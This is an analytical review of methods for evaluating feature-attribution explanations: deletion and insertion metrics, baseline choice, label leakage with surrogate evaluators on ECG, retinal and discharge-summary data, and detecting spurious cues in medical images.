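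Published evaluations differ widely in how they remove features and score the result. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of an image's pixels at a time with a heavily blurred version. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) perturbs 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) per step and records how often the model's answer flips, so a high deletion score is good. Both report "insertion" and "deletion" scores, but these can't be compared between the two papers.

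### Why a fall in confidence can mislead

A model learns from complete inputs during training. To remove features, an evaluator replaces them, which often produces an input unlike any in the training data (an out-of-distribution input). The model's confidence may fall simply because the input is unusual, but the evaluator counts the whole fall as evidence that the removed features were important.

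*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out patches that did not contain the tumour changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely. A deletion test on such a model would count irrelevant patches as important.

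Hase and colleagues argue that a model's output on strange inputs depends on things that an explanation shouldn't reflect, such as the random numbers that initialised the network. They find the usual statement of the problem, that the cause of the fall in confidence is unclear, too weak. In their view, replacing the features is clearly what caused the fall for a single trained model.

Their example is a model trained to classify single words as favourable or unfavourable. If the evaluator replaces the word with a mask token, every input becomes the same token. A word's importance is then the model's confidence for that word minus its confidence for the mask token. The mask token never appeared in the sentiment data, so that data did not determine the model's confidence for it. Two networks could therefore have the same confidence for every real word and still give different importance scores.

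### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Hsia and colleagues used this freedom to inflate the ERASER scores. They trained a detector to identify whether an input was a complete text, only the words an explanation had selected, or the text without those words. They then combined the detector with an ordinary classifier. The combined model classified complete texts as before, but it assigned full confidence to the predicted label when the detector identified the selected words, and zero confidence when it identified the remaining words.

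On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4, and the wrapper did not change predictions or explanations on ordinary reviews. Each explanation selected the top 10% of the words.

| Source of the explanation | Comprehensiveness, original classifier | Comprehensiveness, with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
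| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored higher than every real attribution method did without it. Sufficiency rose much less, because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on the selected words alone, which left little room for improvement. The wrapper also worked on full-text reports of clinical trials, where it raised the comprehensiveness of LIME explanations from 0.16 to 0.66.

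The wrapper experiment shows that a model's behaviour on complete texts places almost no limit on its comprehensiveness score. Comparing scores between different models is therefore especially risky, because a difference may come entirely from how the models treat fragments. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary scores are inflated, since an honest developer would not build such a wrapper.

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) found a similar weakness in images without changing the model. They adjusted heat maps directly to maximise the insertion score. On ResNet50, a standard photograph classifier, these maps scored 0.849, while the best of eleven existing methods scored 0.566. But the maps were fragmented, and they kept 82% of their score after Zhang and McMillan disabled the internal channels that had supported the original prediction. Most other methods kept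 between 38% and 46%. Applying the same optimisation to all-black images produced the requested class in at least 92.8% of cases on every network tested.

The optimised maps had the worst deletion score of any method on ResNet50, at 0.207, so an evaluator who reported both curves would have had some warning. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper can improve both ERASER scores, so an evaluator who reported both would get no such warning.

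### What the remedies cost

Retraining, as in ROAR, includes altered inputs in the training data, but it is slow and evaluates new models instead of the original. Hase and colleagues instead train the model on masked inputs from the start. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets. The evaluator can then test individual explanations on the model that makes the predictions, which neither ROAR nor EVAL-X allows. However, someone must choose this method before training, so it doesn't help with a finished model that the evaluator can't change.

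Training on masked inputs may also work better for some kinds of data than for others. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned models with each feature masked half the time, then measured how much masking still shifted the frequencies of the predicted classes. The remaining shift was 0.006 to 0.007 on three medical tables and 0.001 to 0.027 on three sets of medical images, but 0.15 to 0.17 on two sets of medical exam questions. They used a different type of model and a different replacement for masked features with each kind of data, so these results don't show that text itself caused the larger shift.

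Another remedy, which takes less compute than retraining, is to correct the model's outputs. Sridhar and colleagues fit a linear adjustment that brings the model's predictions on masked inputs closer to its predictions on complete inputs. The adjustment takes seconds to fit and often reduced the shift more than retraining did, but it requires access to the model's output scores.

However, some of the shift they measured may be correct behaviour. A perfect model that can't see the relevant evidence should predict the most common class, which would also shift the class frequencies. They also found that a model's built-in handling of blanks made the shift worse on two of the three tables.

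Generative infilling replaces the removed part with realistic content from a second model. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, explain how this can fail. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an evaluator removes the snow, the generator is likely to put it back, because snow fits the rest of the picture. The prediction then doesn't change, and an attribution that correctly identified the snow gets a poor score. In another example, a structured mask and a random one led to nearly the same reconstructed image, so two very different attributions would get similar deletion scores. Infilling also requires training a generator, whose errors are hard to separate from those of the attribution.

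### Rankings that change with the baseline

Picard and colleagues found, in tests on photographs, that the ranking of attribution methods by deletion score depended heavily on the baseline, so a comparison made with one baseline may not hold with another. They computed insertion and deletion scores for 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 classifier with 11 baselines, including black, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. They found the same dependence in 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer, a newer type of network, with nine baselines.

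The insertion ranking was much more stable than the deletion ranking on ResNet50, but only slightly more stable on the transformer. Picard and colleagues don't take the stability on ResNet50 as a sign of reliability, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Insertion starts from an image made only of baseline values, and they argue that it favors whichever method brings the image close to the training data fastest. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data, but which method scored best depended on the baseline.

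A linear model shows why some dependence is unavoidable. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by the feature's weight times its value, so the best deletion order ranks features by that product. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produces this ranking. If the evaluator instead adds random noise to each feature, the best order depends only on the weights.

Picard and colleagues conclude that noise between 0 and 1 favours simple saliency maps, which rank features by weight, but this part of their proof has a sign error. Such noise raises each feature by one half on average, so disturbing the features with the largest weights first raises the output most and gives the worst deletion score. Ranking by weight would be best if the noise lowered the features. The error doesn't affect their main point, because the best order still differs between the two baselines.

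They also identify a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar to the model. A good baseline should do both, but none of the existing baselines they tested did. ResNet50 even confidently classified images that contained only baseline values. As an alternative, they generate an image that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. It balances the two goals better, but it has to be made separately for each network.

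The evaluation can also replace removed features with different values from those the attribution method uses. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), the evaluation uses random draws from a standard normal distribution, and SHAP's average insertion score is lower than that of a random ranking. The score alone doesn't show whether SHAP did badly or gave a reasonable answer for its own replacement values.

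### When black is the disease

In medical data, the baseline value may itself be a sign of illness, a problem that rarely arises with photographs. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give two examples. Manometry records pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing, and some disorders appear as an absence of pressure. A pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung, can appear as a dark area on a chest X-ray.

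Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If the diseased area and the baseline are both black, the difference is zero, so the attribution is also zero no matter how much the classifier relies on that area.

Geiger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, which they call semantic missingness. The baseline must give the classifier no evidence of the disease, look like a plausible medical image, and stay close to the patient's own image. They use a counterfactual as the baseline, meaning a generated image of the same patient without the disease, and they produce it in two ways. One method compresses the patient's image into a short code with a variational autoencoder, then adjusts the code until the classifier labels the decoded image healthy. The other uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then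 removes it while steering towards the healthy class.

The baselines were tested on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with pneumothorax and 277 brain scans with tumours. The table gives the share of total attribution that fell outside the region experts had marked, so lower is better.

| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
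| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| 50 random training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The healthy baselines did best on manometry and brain scans, and the diffusion version did best on chest X-rays. Tumours are mostly bright on these brain scans, and black was by far the best of the simple baselines there. On chest X-rays, where the disease is dark, white did slightly better than black. Manometry doesn't fit this pattern. Black beat white there, perhaps because only some of the six classes involve low pressure. Images of other healthy people were a poor substitute for a healthy version of the same patient. When fifty of them were used as baselines, 82% of the attribution fell outside the marked region on manometry and 74% on brain scans.

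The gains on chest X-rays were small, and even the best baseline put 85% of the attribution in the wrong place by the experts' standard. The generated images may be part of the reason, because they were not much closer to real healthy images than the diseased X-rays were. The diseased X-rays had a distance of 414, and their supposedly healthy versions had distances of 348 and 388. For brain scans, the autoencoder reduced the distance from 1,240 to 291.

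Geiger and colleagues measured plausibility, as overlap with an expert's outline, partly because removal-based tests had failed a check. For that check, they took the attributions from the black baseline and erased everything outside the outlined region. If deletion measured medically meaningful faithfulness, the resulting map should have scored well, but it did not do so consistently on any of the three datasets. The results also varied with the replacement value, even when one of the options was the average healthy image. The classifiers may have used information outside the outlines, or the altered images may have made their predictions unreliable. Geiger and colleagues could not tell which, so they did not use the tests to measure quality.

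Using a healthy baseline also assumes that disease is a change to an otherwise healthy body, and it works best if that change is confined to one area. Geiger and colleagues confirmed the benefit in a controlled experiment that inserted tumour-shaped objects into healthy brain scans, so the original scan was the exact healthy version. Attributions became steadily worse as the baseline moved away from the original scan. But the inserted objects met the assumption by design, so the experiment did not test whether real diseases meet it.

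A patient with a condition that affects the whole body may have many possible healthy versions. Heart failure can change weight, sodium and kidney function together, and it isn't obvious which values the healthy record should contain. Geiger and colleagues note that Duell, Seisenberger and Fan had already used counterfactual baselines on tabular medical records, but had not compared them with other baselines. A healthy baseline is also the wrong contrast when a doctor wants to know why the model chose one disease over another.

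Multiplying by the difference between the image and the baseline hides a dark lesion when the baseline is black, and it can also hide a spurious feature when the baseline is a generated healthy image. If the generator leaves a scanner mark unchanged, the mark is identical in both images and gets an attribution of zero, even if the classifier depends on it.

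## Does detection of leaked label information work on clinical data?

Surrogate evaluators avoid many of the problems with replacing features. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) carried out the most direct early test of such an evaluator on medical data, scoring ten attribution methods on electrocardiograms (ECGs), retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. Their surrogate works like EVAL-X, but they used it to study label leakage. Leakage occurs when a method uses the true label to produce an explanation, and the explanation then conveys information about the label that the full input does not contain.

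### How an explanation leaks the label

LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients explain one class at a time. The features that count towards "readmitted" differ from those that count towards "not readmitted", so the user has to choose a class. Jethani and colleagues call such methods class-dependent. An evaluator with labelled data can choose the true class, which leaks information about the label into the explanation.

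They give the example of a discharge summary containing the phrase "pt denies chest pain". Based on the whole summary, the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. The word "denies" lowers that chance, so an explanation of "readmitted" ranks it near the bottom and a short explanation omits it. Without the word, the patient seems to have chest pain and an 80% chance of readmission. If the evaluator asked for this explanation because the patient was readmitted, the omission makes the true outcome look more predictable than it was.

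An explanation of this kind can even predict the label better than the full input does. To prove this, Jethani and colleagues use two features. One is a random number between 0 and 1, and the other always equals 0.5. The label is 1 with a probability equal to their average. If the random number is 0.2, for example, the label is 1 with probability 0.35. When the label turns out to be 1, the explanation shows only the constant, which raises the predicted probability of that label to 0.5. When the label is 0, the explanation shows only the random number, which gives that label a probability of 0.65, the same as the full input does. The explanation therefore never makes the true label less likely than the full input does, and it sometimes makes it more likely. Over all cases, the average log probability of the true label is about −0.55 given the one feature shown, against −0.65 given both.

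An explanation produced from the input alone can't do this on average, because nothing computed from the input contains more information about the label than the input does. This also applies to class-dependent methods that explain the model's predicted class, since the prediction is computed from the input.

Explaining the predicted class can still mislead about individual patients. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that gives a patient a 52% risk of death and a clinician who has time to read only the highlighted parts of the notes. If the highlights all support the prediction, the clinician misses reassuring findings that might have affected the patient's care. The formal result is weaker than this example because it proves only that an explanation can overstate a class's probability. In the proof, an explanation shows one feature and makes a class look 75% likely when its probability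 is 50%. A method that showed the same feature for every patient would overstate the probability just as much in this case. Any short explanation can omit contrary evidence, but the concern is that class-dependent methods do so systematically.

### Keeping the whole distribution

Distribution-aware methods don't ask the user to choose a class. They favour features that keep the predicted probabilities of all classes close to those for the full input. REAL-X is one such method, and Jethani and colleagues added two more, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. SHAP-KL gives a set of features $S$ the value

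$$v(S) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. It then averages each feature's contribution over all orders, as SHAP does. In the readmission example, the summary without "denies" has a value of about −0.16, because it suggests 80% instead of 55%. Restoring the word raises the value to zero, so this step counts in the word's favour. SHAP for the class "readmitted" would count the same step against it. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to estimate these scores in one pass.

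*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) proves that the scores for one input add up to the divergence between the prediction for that input and the overall class frequencies. If a patient's predicted risk equals the average risk, the scores therefore sum to zero, even if strong findings point in opposite directions. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) had already considered using this divergence in Shapley values.

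### The inclusion curve

To score an attribution method, Jethani and colleagues show the surrogate only the top $n$ per cent of each patient's features and record the average log probability of the true label. Plotting this average for $n$ from 0 to 100 gives an inclusion curve, and the area under it is the iAUC:

$$\text{iAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid \text{top } n\% \text{ of } x)\big].$$

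The score can't exceed zero, and higher is better. Jethani and colleagues computed the curve at 13 values of $n$ and joined the points with straight lines.

They prove that, with a perfect surrogate and no access to the true label, the method with the best possible iAUC is distribution-aware. This follows from scoring with log probabilities, so in theory the kind of method they propose has an advantage on this measure. But none of the three distribution-aware methods maximises iAUC directly, so a class-dependent method can still score better.

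The area also gives equal weight to every length of explanation, so half the weight goes to explanations that keep more than half of the input, which few clinicians would want to read. A single ranking may not be best at every length. Suppose two features together determine the label but predict little separately, while a third almost determines it alone. The best one-feature explanation is the third feature, but the best two-feature explanation is the other two. For a clinic that plans to show 10% of each record, the curve at 10% is therefore more useful than the area.

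### Ten methods on three kinds of data

| | ECGs (PTB-XL) | Retinal photographs (EyePACS) | Discharge summaries (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction | Grade diabetic eye disease in five classes | Predict readmission within 30 days |
| Size of dataset | 21,430 | 88,702 | 5,926 |
| Cases used to test explanations | 2,163 | 2,500 | 584 |
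| Class frequencies in the dataset | 7.75% with the block | 73.5% normal, 2% in the rarest class | 50% readmitted, after balancing |
| Units that an explanation ranks | 125 segments of 0.08 seconds | 289 square patches | Tokens, in passages of 128 |
| AUROC of original model and surrogate, full input | 0.997 and 0.997 | 0.947 and 0.951 | 0.775 and 0.774 |

Jethani and colleagues trained one surrogate for each dataset, using the same architecture as the original model. They tested seven class-dependent methods, including FastSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores with a trained network, and SHAP-S, which computes them from a surrogate's outputs. They left Grad-CAM out of the text experiment because it requires a convolutional network, and REAL-X because its training failed at all five settings they tried.

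They first gave the class-dependent methods the true labels. On all three datasets, many of these methods scored higher with part of the input than the surrogate did with all of it. They then repeated the comparison with the predicted class, which gave the iAUC scores below. The last row, added for comparison, is the score for always predicting the class frequencies of the test set.

| Method | ECGs | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
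|---|---|---|---|
| *Distribution-aware* | | | |
| REAL-X | **−0.068** | −1.879 | – |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | **−1.400** | −0.634 |
| *Class-dependent, predicted class* | | | |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | **−0.614** |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | **−0.614** |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
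| Integrated Gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |
| *Class frequencies only* | about −0.27 | −1.61 | −0.69 |

A different method scores best on each of the three datasets, but only FastSHAP-KL's lead on the retinal photographs is clear. On the ECGs and the discharge summaries, the 95% confidence intervals of the top four methods overlap.

Other changes are much larger than the margin of error. Grad-CAM falls from second place on the ECGs to last on the retinal photographs, REAL-X falls from first to ninth, and Integrated Gradients rises from ninth to second. The rank correlation between the two datasets is about −0.4, so a hospital that used the ECG results to choose a method for retinal photographs would have done no better than chance. These changes could come from either the methods or the evaluator.

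Five of the methods, including all three distribution-aware ones, also use a surrogate to produce their explanations. These methods may score better if that surrogate makes the same errors as the one used to score them.

### Leakage or a faulty surrogate?

If part of the input scores higher than the full input, the explanation may have leaked the label, or the surrogate model may be better at predicting from partial inputs than from complete ones. Jethani and colleagues separated the two causes with SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which can't leak on average. If the features selected by either method score higher than the full input, the surrogate must be the cause.

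This happened twice, with FastSHAP-KL on the retinal photographs and SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries. Both times the excess was small, and smaller than that of the class-dependent methods that had used the true label. Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage caused most of the class-dependent methods' excess. A test on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, fits this conclusion, because SHAP-S with the true label outscored the full input and SHAP-KL did not.

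The comparison gives only a lower limit on the surrogate's error. A partial input normally contains less information than the full one, so it should score lower. If it scores slightly higher, the error is larger than that difference, because it also offset the lost information. The error can also differ between methods, because they select different features and the surrogate may handle some selections better than others. The comparison between SHAP-S and SHAP-KL is the most convincing, since they use the same Shapley calculation and differ in how they value a set of features. It is good evidence that leakage occurs on clinical data, but it doesn't show how much of any one method's score comes from leakage.

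Puli, Ranganath and colleagues later described the retinal experiment as a case where a misestimated surrogate scores short explanations above the full input. They suggest better calibration as one remedy.

Jethani and colleagues checked their surrogates only on complete inputs and only by AUROC. AUROC depends on the order of the predicted probabilities, whereas iAUC depends on their exact values. A surrogate could therefore pass the check and still be badly overconfident when given only a tenth of a photograph.

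### Scores worse than guessing

With five equally common classes, assigning each a probability of one fifth gives a score of −1.61. Five of the ten methods score below this on the retinal photographs, although the difference for SHAP-S is within the margin of error. Taken literally, these scores mean that a user would do better by guessing than by using those methods' explanations.

The class frequencies suggest another reading, though this is an inference that Jethani and colleagues did not test. Normal eyes made up 73.5% of the full dataset, but the test set contained equal numbers of each class. If the surrogate learned from the original mix, as their description implies, it should predict "normal" with a probability of 73.5% when the whole photograph is hidden. That prediction scores −2.49 on the balanced test set, so the curve starts far below −1.61. A low area may therefore partly reflect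 how much of the photograph the surrogate needs to overcome its initial bias towards "normal". Overconfidence on partial photographs, or poor attributions, could also produce low scores.

The change in class mix also undermines the guarantee about leakage, which assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the surrogate's training data. In an invented example, a disease affects 10% of patients, and two independent tests each come back positive for 60% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The explanation shows only one result, which is a positive one if there is any. For a patient with one positive and one negative result, the true risk is 14%, but the positive result alone suggests 25%.

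Whether this explanation outscores the full input depends on the test set. In the original population, it scores 0.03 nats lower than both results together. In a test set where half the patients are ill, it scores 0.04 nats higher, because overstating the risk now improves the score more often. This happens even though the explanation never used the true label and the surrogate makes no error for the population it learned from. The small excess of FastSHAP-KL on the retinal photographs could have arisen in the same way, and so could part of its lead.

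### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment on all three kinds of data. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) instead derived the conditions under which a selection method can't leak, argued that existing methods don't meet them, and proposed one that does.

In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test on ECGs. They used the same ECG collection and included the same diagnosis, right bundle branch block, along with three others. They measured how much of each attribution fell in the part of the heartbeat that clinical guidelines associate with the diagnosis. A score of 0% is no better than random, and 100% means the whole attribution is in that part.

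For right bundle branch block, Integrated Gradients scored 94% for agreement with guidelines, the second-highest of 13 methods, although its iAUC had been the second-lowest of ten. SmoothGrad did poorly in both studies. The two results for Integrated Gradients don't contradict each other, because agreement with guidelines measures plausibility and the studies used different models. Gumpfer and colleagues also observed that methods of this type mostly highlight the heartbeat's tallest peak, but the diagnosis depends on the shape of the whole spike. Their measure gives full credit for the peak alone, while a surrogate may need more of the shape, which could explain the low iAUC.

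Their results for other diagnoses show that a method's score depends heavily on the task. Integrated Gradients scored −15% for myocardial ischaemia (reduced blood supply to the heart muscle) because the relevant part of the signal is nearly flat. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random on at least one diagnosis. Jethani and colleagues tested one diagnosis per dataset, so their ECG ranking may apply only to bundle branch block.

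### Why clinical data strain the surrogate

Rare outcomes make an average score hard to interpret. About 92% of the ECGs in the collection don't show the block, so iAUC mostly measures explanations of recordings without it and can hide a large difference between the classes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) found that attributions in two datasets of simulated signals with known answers scored more than twice as well for one class as for the other. A second measure usually favoured the opposite class.

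Balancing the classes also has drawbacks. In the retinal experiment, it created a mismatch between training and testing. For the discharge summaries, it meant discarding most patients who were not readmitted. That left about 4,700 summaries for training the surrogate, which had to learn to predict readmission from any subset of the words.

There are far too many subsets for any dataset to cover. Even after Jethani and colleagues grouped each ECG into 125 segments, there were $2^{125}$ possible subsets, about $4 \times 10^{37}$. The surrogate can be trained on only a tiny fraction of them and must generalise to the rest.

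The accuracy of the model being explained can also affect a score. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compared two ECG models in an epilepsy study, one using colour-coded signals and the other monochrome ones. The colour model's explanations appeared more faithful, but it also detected 85 of 125 at-risk heartbeats, against 23 for the monochrome model. Its faithfulness scores correlated with the predicted risk at 0.91 or higher. Its advantage in faithfulness disappeared on the 20 heartbeats that both models classified correctly. Differences in iAUC between datasets can also reflect model accuracy. LIME scores −0.095 on ECGs and −0.614 on discharge summaries largely because the block is rare and easy to detect, while readmission is hard to predict.

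Clinical data also rarely come with a correct explanation to check the surrogate against. Jethani and colleagues mention a network that predicts diabetes from an ECG, but doctors don't yet know what in the signal reveals the disease, so an expert can't mark the right part of the recording. Even when experts can explain their own decisions, other explanations may not match theirs well. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) compared human explanations for the diagnosis codes assigned to clinical notes with explanations from several sources. The coding models' explanations matched very poorly, and even the best alternative, from the language model Gemini 2 Flash, had an F1 score of at most 37%. A poor match could mean that an explanation is wrong, or that the coding model relies on different evidence from the experts.

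## Can attributions reveal spurious features in medical images?

Researchers plant features in medical images to test whether attributions can reveal that a model relies on the wrong evidence. In an example from MIT News, a network that seems to detect cancer in mammograms may be responding to a watermark or timestamp that happens to accompany tumours.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner point out in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023) that performance measures can miss a spurious feature if the test images come from the same source as the training images. The timestamp then predicts tumours in both, so a model that relies on it can still be accurate on the test images.

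Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) studied models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. According to *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), interpretability methods showed that some such models relied on confounding factors rather than signs of the disease. DeGrave told CLP Magazine that a model of this kind often fails when it is used at a new hospital. The case shows that attributions can help expose spurious features, but it can't show how often they miss them, because nobody has a full list of the cues that a real model relies on.

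### Planting a cue and confirming that the model uses it

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in the training images for three tasks. The tasks were to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and to tell ten dog breeds apart in ordinary photographs. For each task, they added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

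A model trained on such images could still ignore the cue, so they measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took clean images that the model did not assign to the chosen class $j$, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

They called a model "spurious" if the score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then used four attribution methods to compute heat maps for both kinds of model.

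An examiner who already suspects that the model relies on the tag can pick X-rays that contain it and check whether the heat map highlights that corner. Without that suspicion, they may only look at X-rays without a tag, where the heat map cannot highlight it.

Whether an attribution map can reveal a spurious cue also depends on where the cue is in the image. A tag or a chest drain occupies one place, so a map can highlight it. Other cues are diffuse. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image. Blur is also diffuse, because it is a relation between neighbouring pixels.

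### Maps that highlight the tag when the model ignores it

Adebayo and colleagues scored each map by comparing it with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look. They counted values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the scores for images that contain the tag.

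| Method | Hand X-rays: model relies on tag | Hand X-rays: model ignores tag | Knee X-rays: relies | Knee X-rays: ignores | Dog photographs: relies | Dog photographs: ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

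The maps resemble the ideal map both for models that rely on the tag and for models that ignore it. An evaluator who tested only models that rely on the tag would think the methods work, and work best on dog photographs. On those photographs, the scores for the two kinds of model are almost indistinguishable, and the plain gradient scores higher for the model that ignores the tag. The difference in scores is largest on hand X-rays, where it ranges from 0.09 to 0.21. A high score on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect reliance on the tag, whether in those images or in medical ones.

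Part of this overlap may be legitimate, because a model with a spurious score below 0.1 could still respond slightly to the tag without changing its prediction. For the other kind of model, the spurious score shows that the tag can switch the prediction, but the model may also use the bones. A faithful map would then highlight both, so the ideal map is too strict here as well.

Guided backpropagation, the method that failed the randomisation check, has the highest score on all three tasks. This may be because a method that traces sharp edges whatever the model does would also highlight a tag. The order of the other three methods reverses between the hand and knee X-rays, but their scores are close on both.

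When the cue was blur, the scores of models that relied on it fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods work poorly for cues that aren't plainly visible. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the tag, because the paper's results for hand X-rays seem inconsistent. The main results give scores of 0.13 to 0.21, but an appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison under another name.

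An examiner who suspects that a model relies on a tag in the image can test this without attributions, by pasting the tag onto clean images and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which models relied on spurious features. Attributions would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody suspects.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues imitated an examiner who doesn't suspect a cue by comparing the maps of spurious and normal models on images without any cue. If the maps look alike, the examiner can't use them to tell that a model is spurious. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't conclusively detect an unknown cue.

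On their scale, though, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so most of the methods produced different maps for the two models. The tag may not be the reason, because two normal models that start training from different random weights might differ just as much. The published tables don't include that comparison.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. Besides heat maps, the study included TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the user names, and a ranking of the most influential training images.

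| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The figures are median ratings. Heat maps made people slightly more cautious about the spurious model, but the typical participant was still undecided. A warning made no difference to the median. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. The earlier *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found a similar result with birds on sky backgrounds and dogs in front of bamboo. The attributions identified the planted backgrounds, but users did not convincingly reject the model. Both studies used ordinary photographs, so they don't show how a radiologist would respond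 to a heat map of an X-ray.

### Is the fault in the maps or in the score?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They tested the scores on simple pictures of hearts and ovals with a planted stripe. A made-up heat map that always highlighted the right place scored 1.000 for finding a known cue, and a map of random noise scored 0.965. In the test for unknown cues, the made-up map scored 0.991 and the noise map scored 0.996.

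Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023. The constants in the SSIM formula, which depend on the assumed range of pixel values, may explain the discrepancy. If the values in the heat maps are tiny compared with that range, the constants dominate and any two maps get a high similarity score. A score of 0.65 is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator has also scored a random map in the same way.

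Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on heat maps from 70 models of each kind to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the maps contain no usable information about the cue.

With Integrated Gradients, accuracy was between 72% and 83% on one set of drawn shapes and at least 98.7% on another. On the second set, it stayed above 98% even for images that contained no cue and belonged to an unrelated class. People could see nothing suspicious in those maps. On both sets, accuracy was lowest for noise spread over the whole image, the only diffuse cue in the test.

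The maps can therefore contain information about a cue that the examiner can't see, but a hospital would find it hard to extract. The classifier learned from models with the same planted cue it later had to detect, so whoever trains it must already know what to plant. It also requires dozens of models of each kind, and Cardozo and colleagues tested it only on synthetic shapes.

### A cue that is missing from the image

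The absence of a spurious feature can also cause an error. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows in ordinary photographs. The training images of sheep had a red square in the corner, but the test images did not, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The missing square caused the error, but a heat map of the test image could not highlight it.

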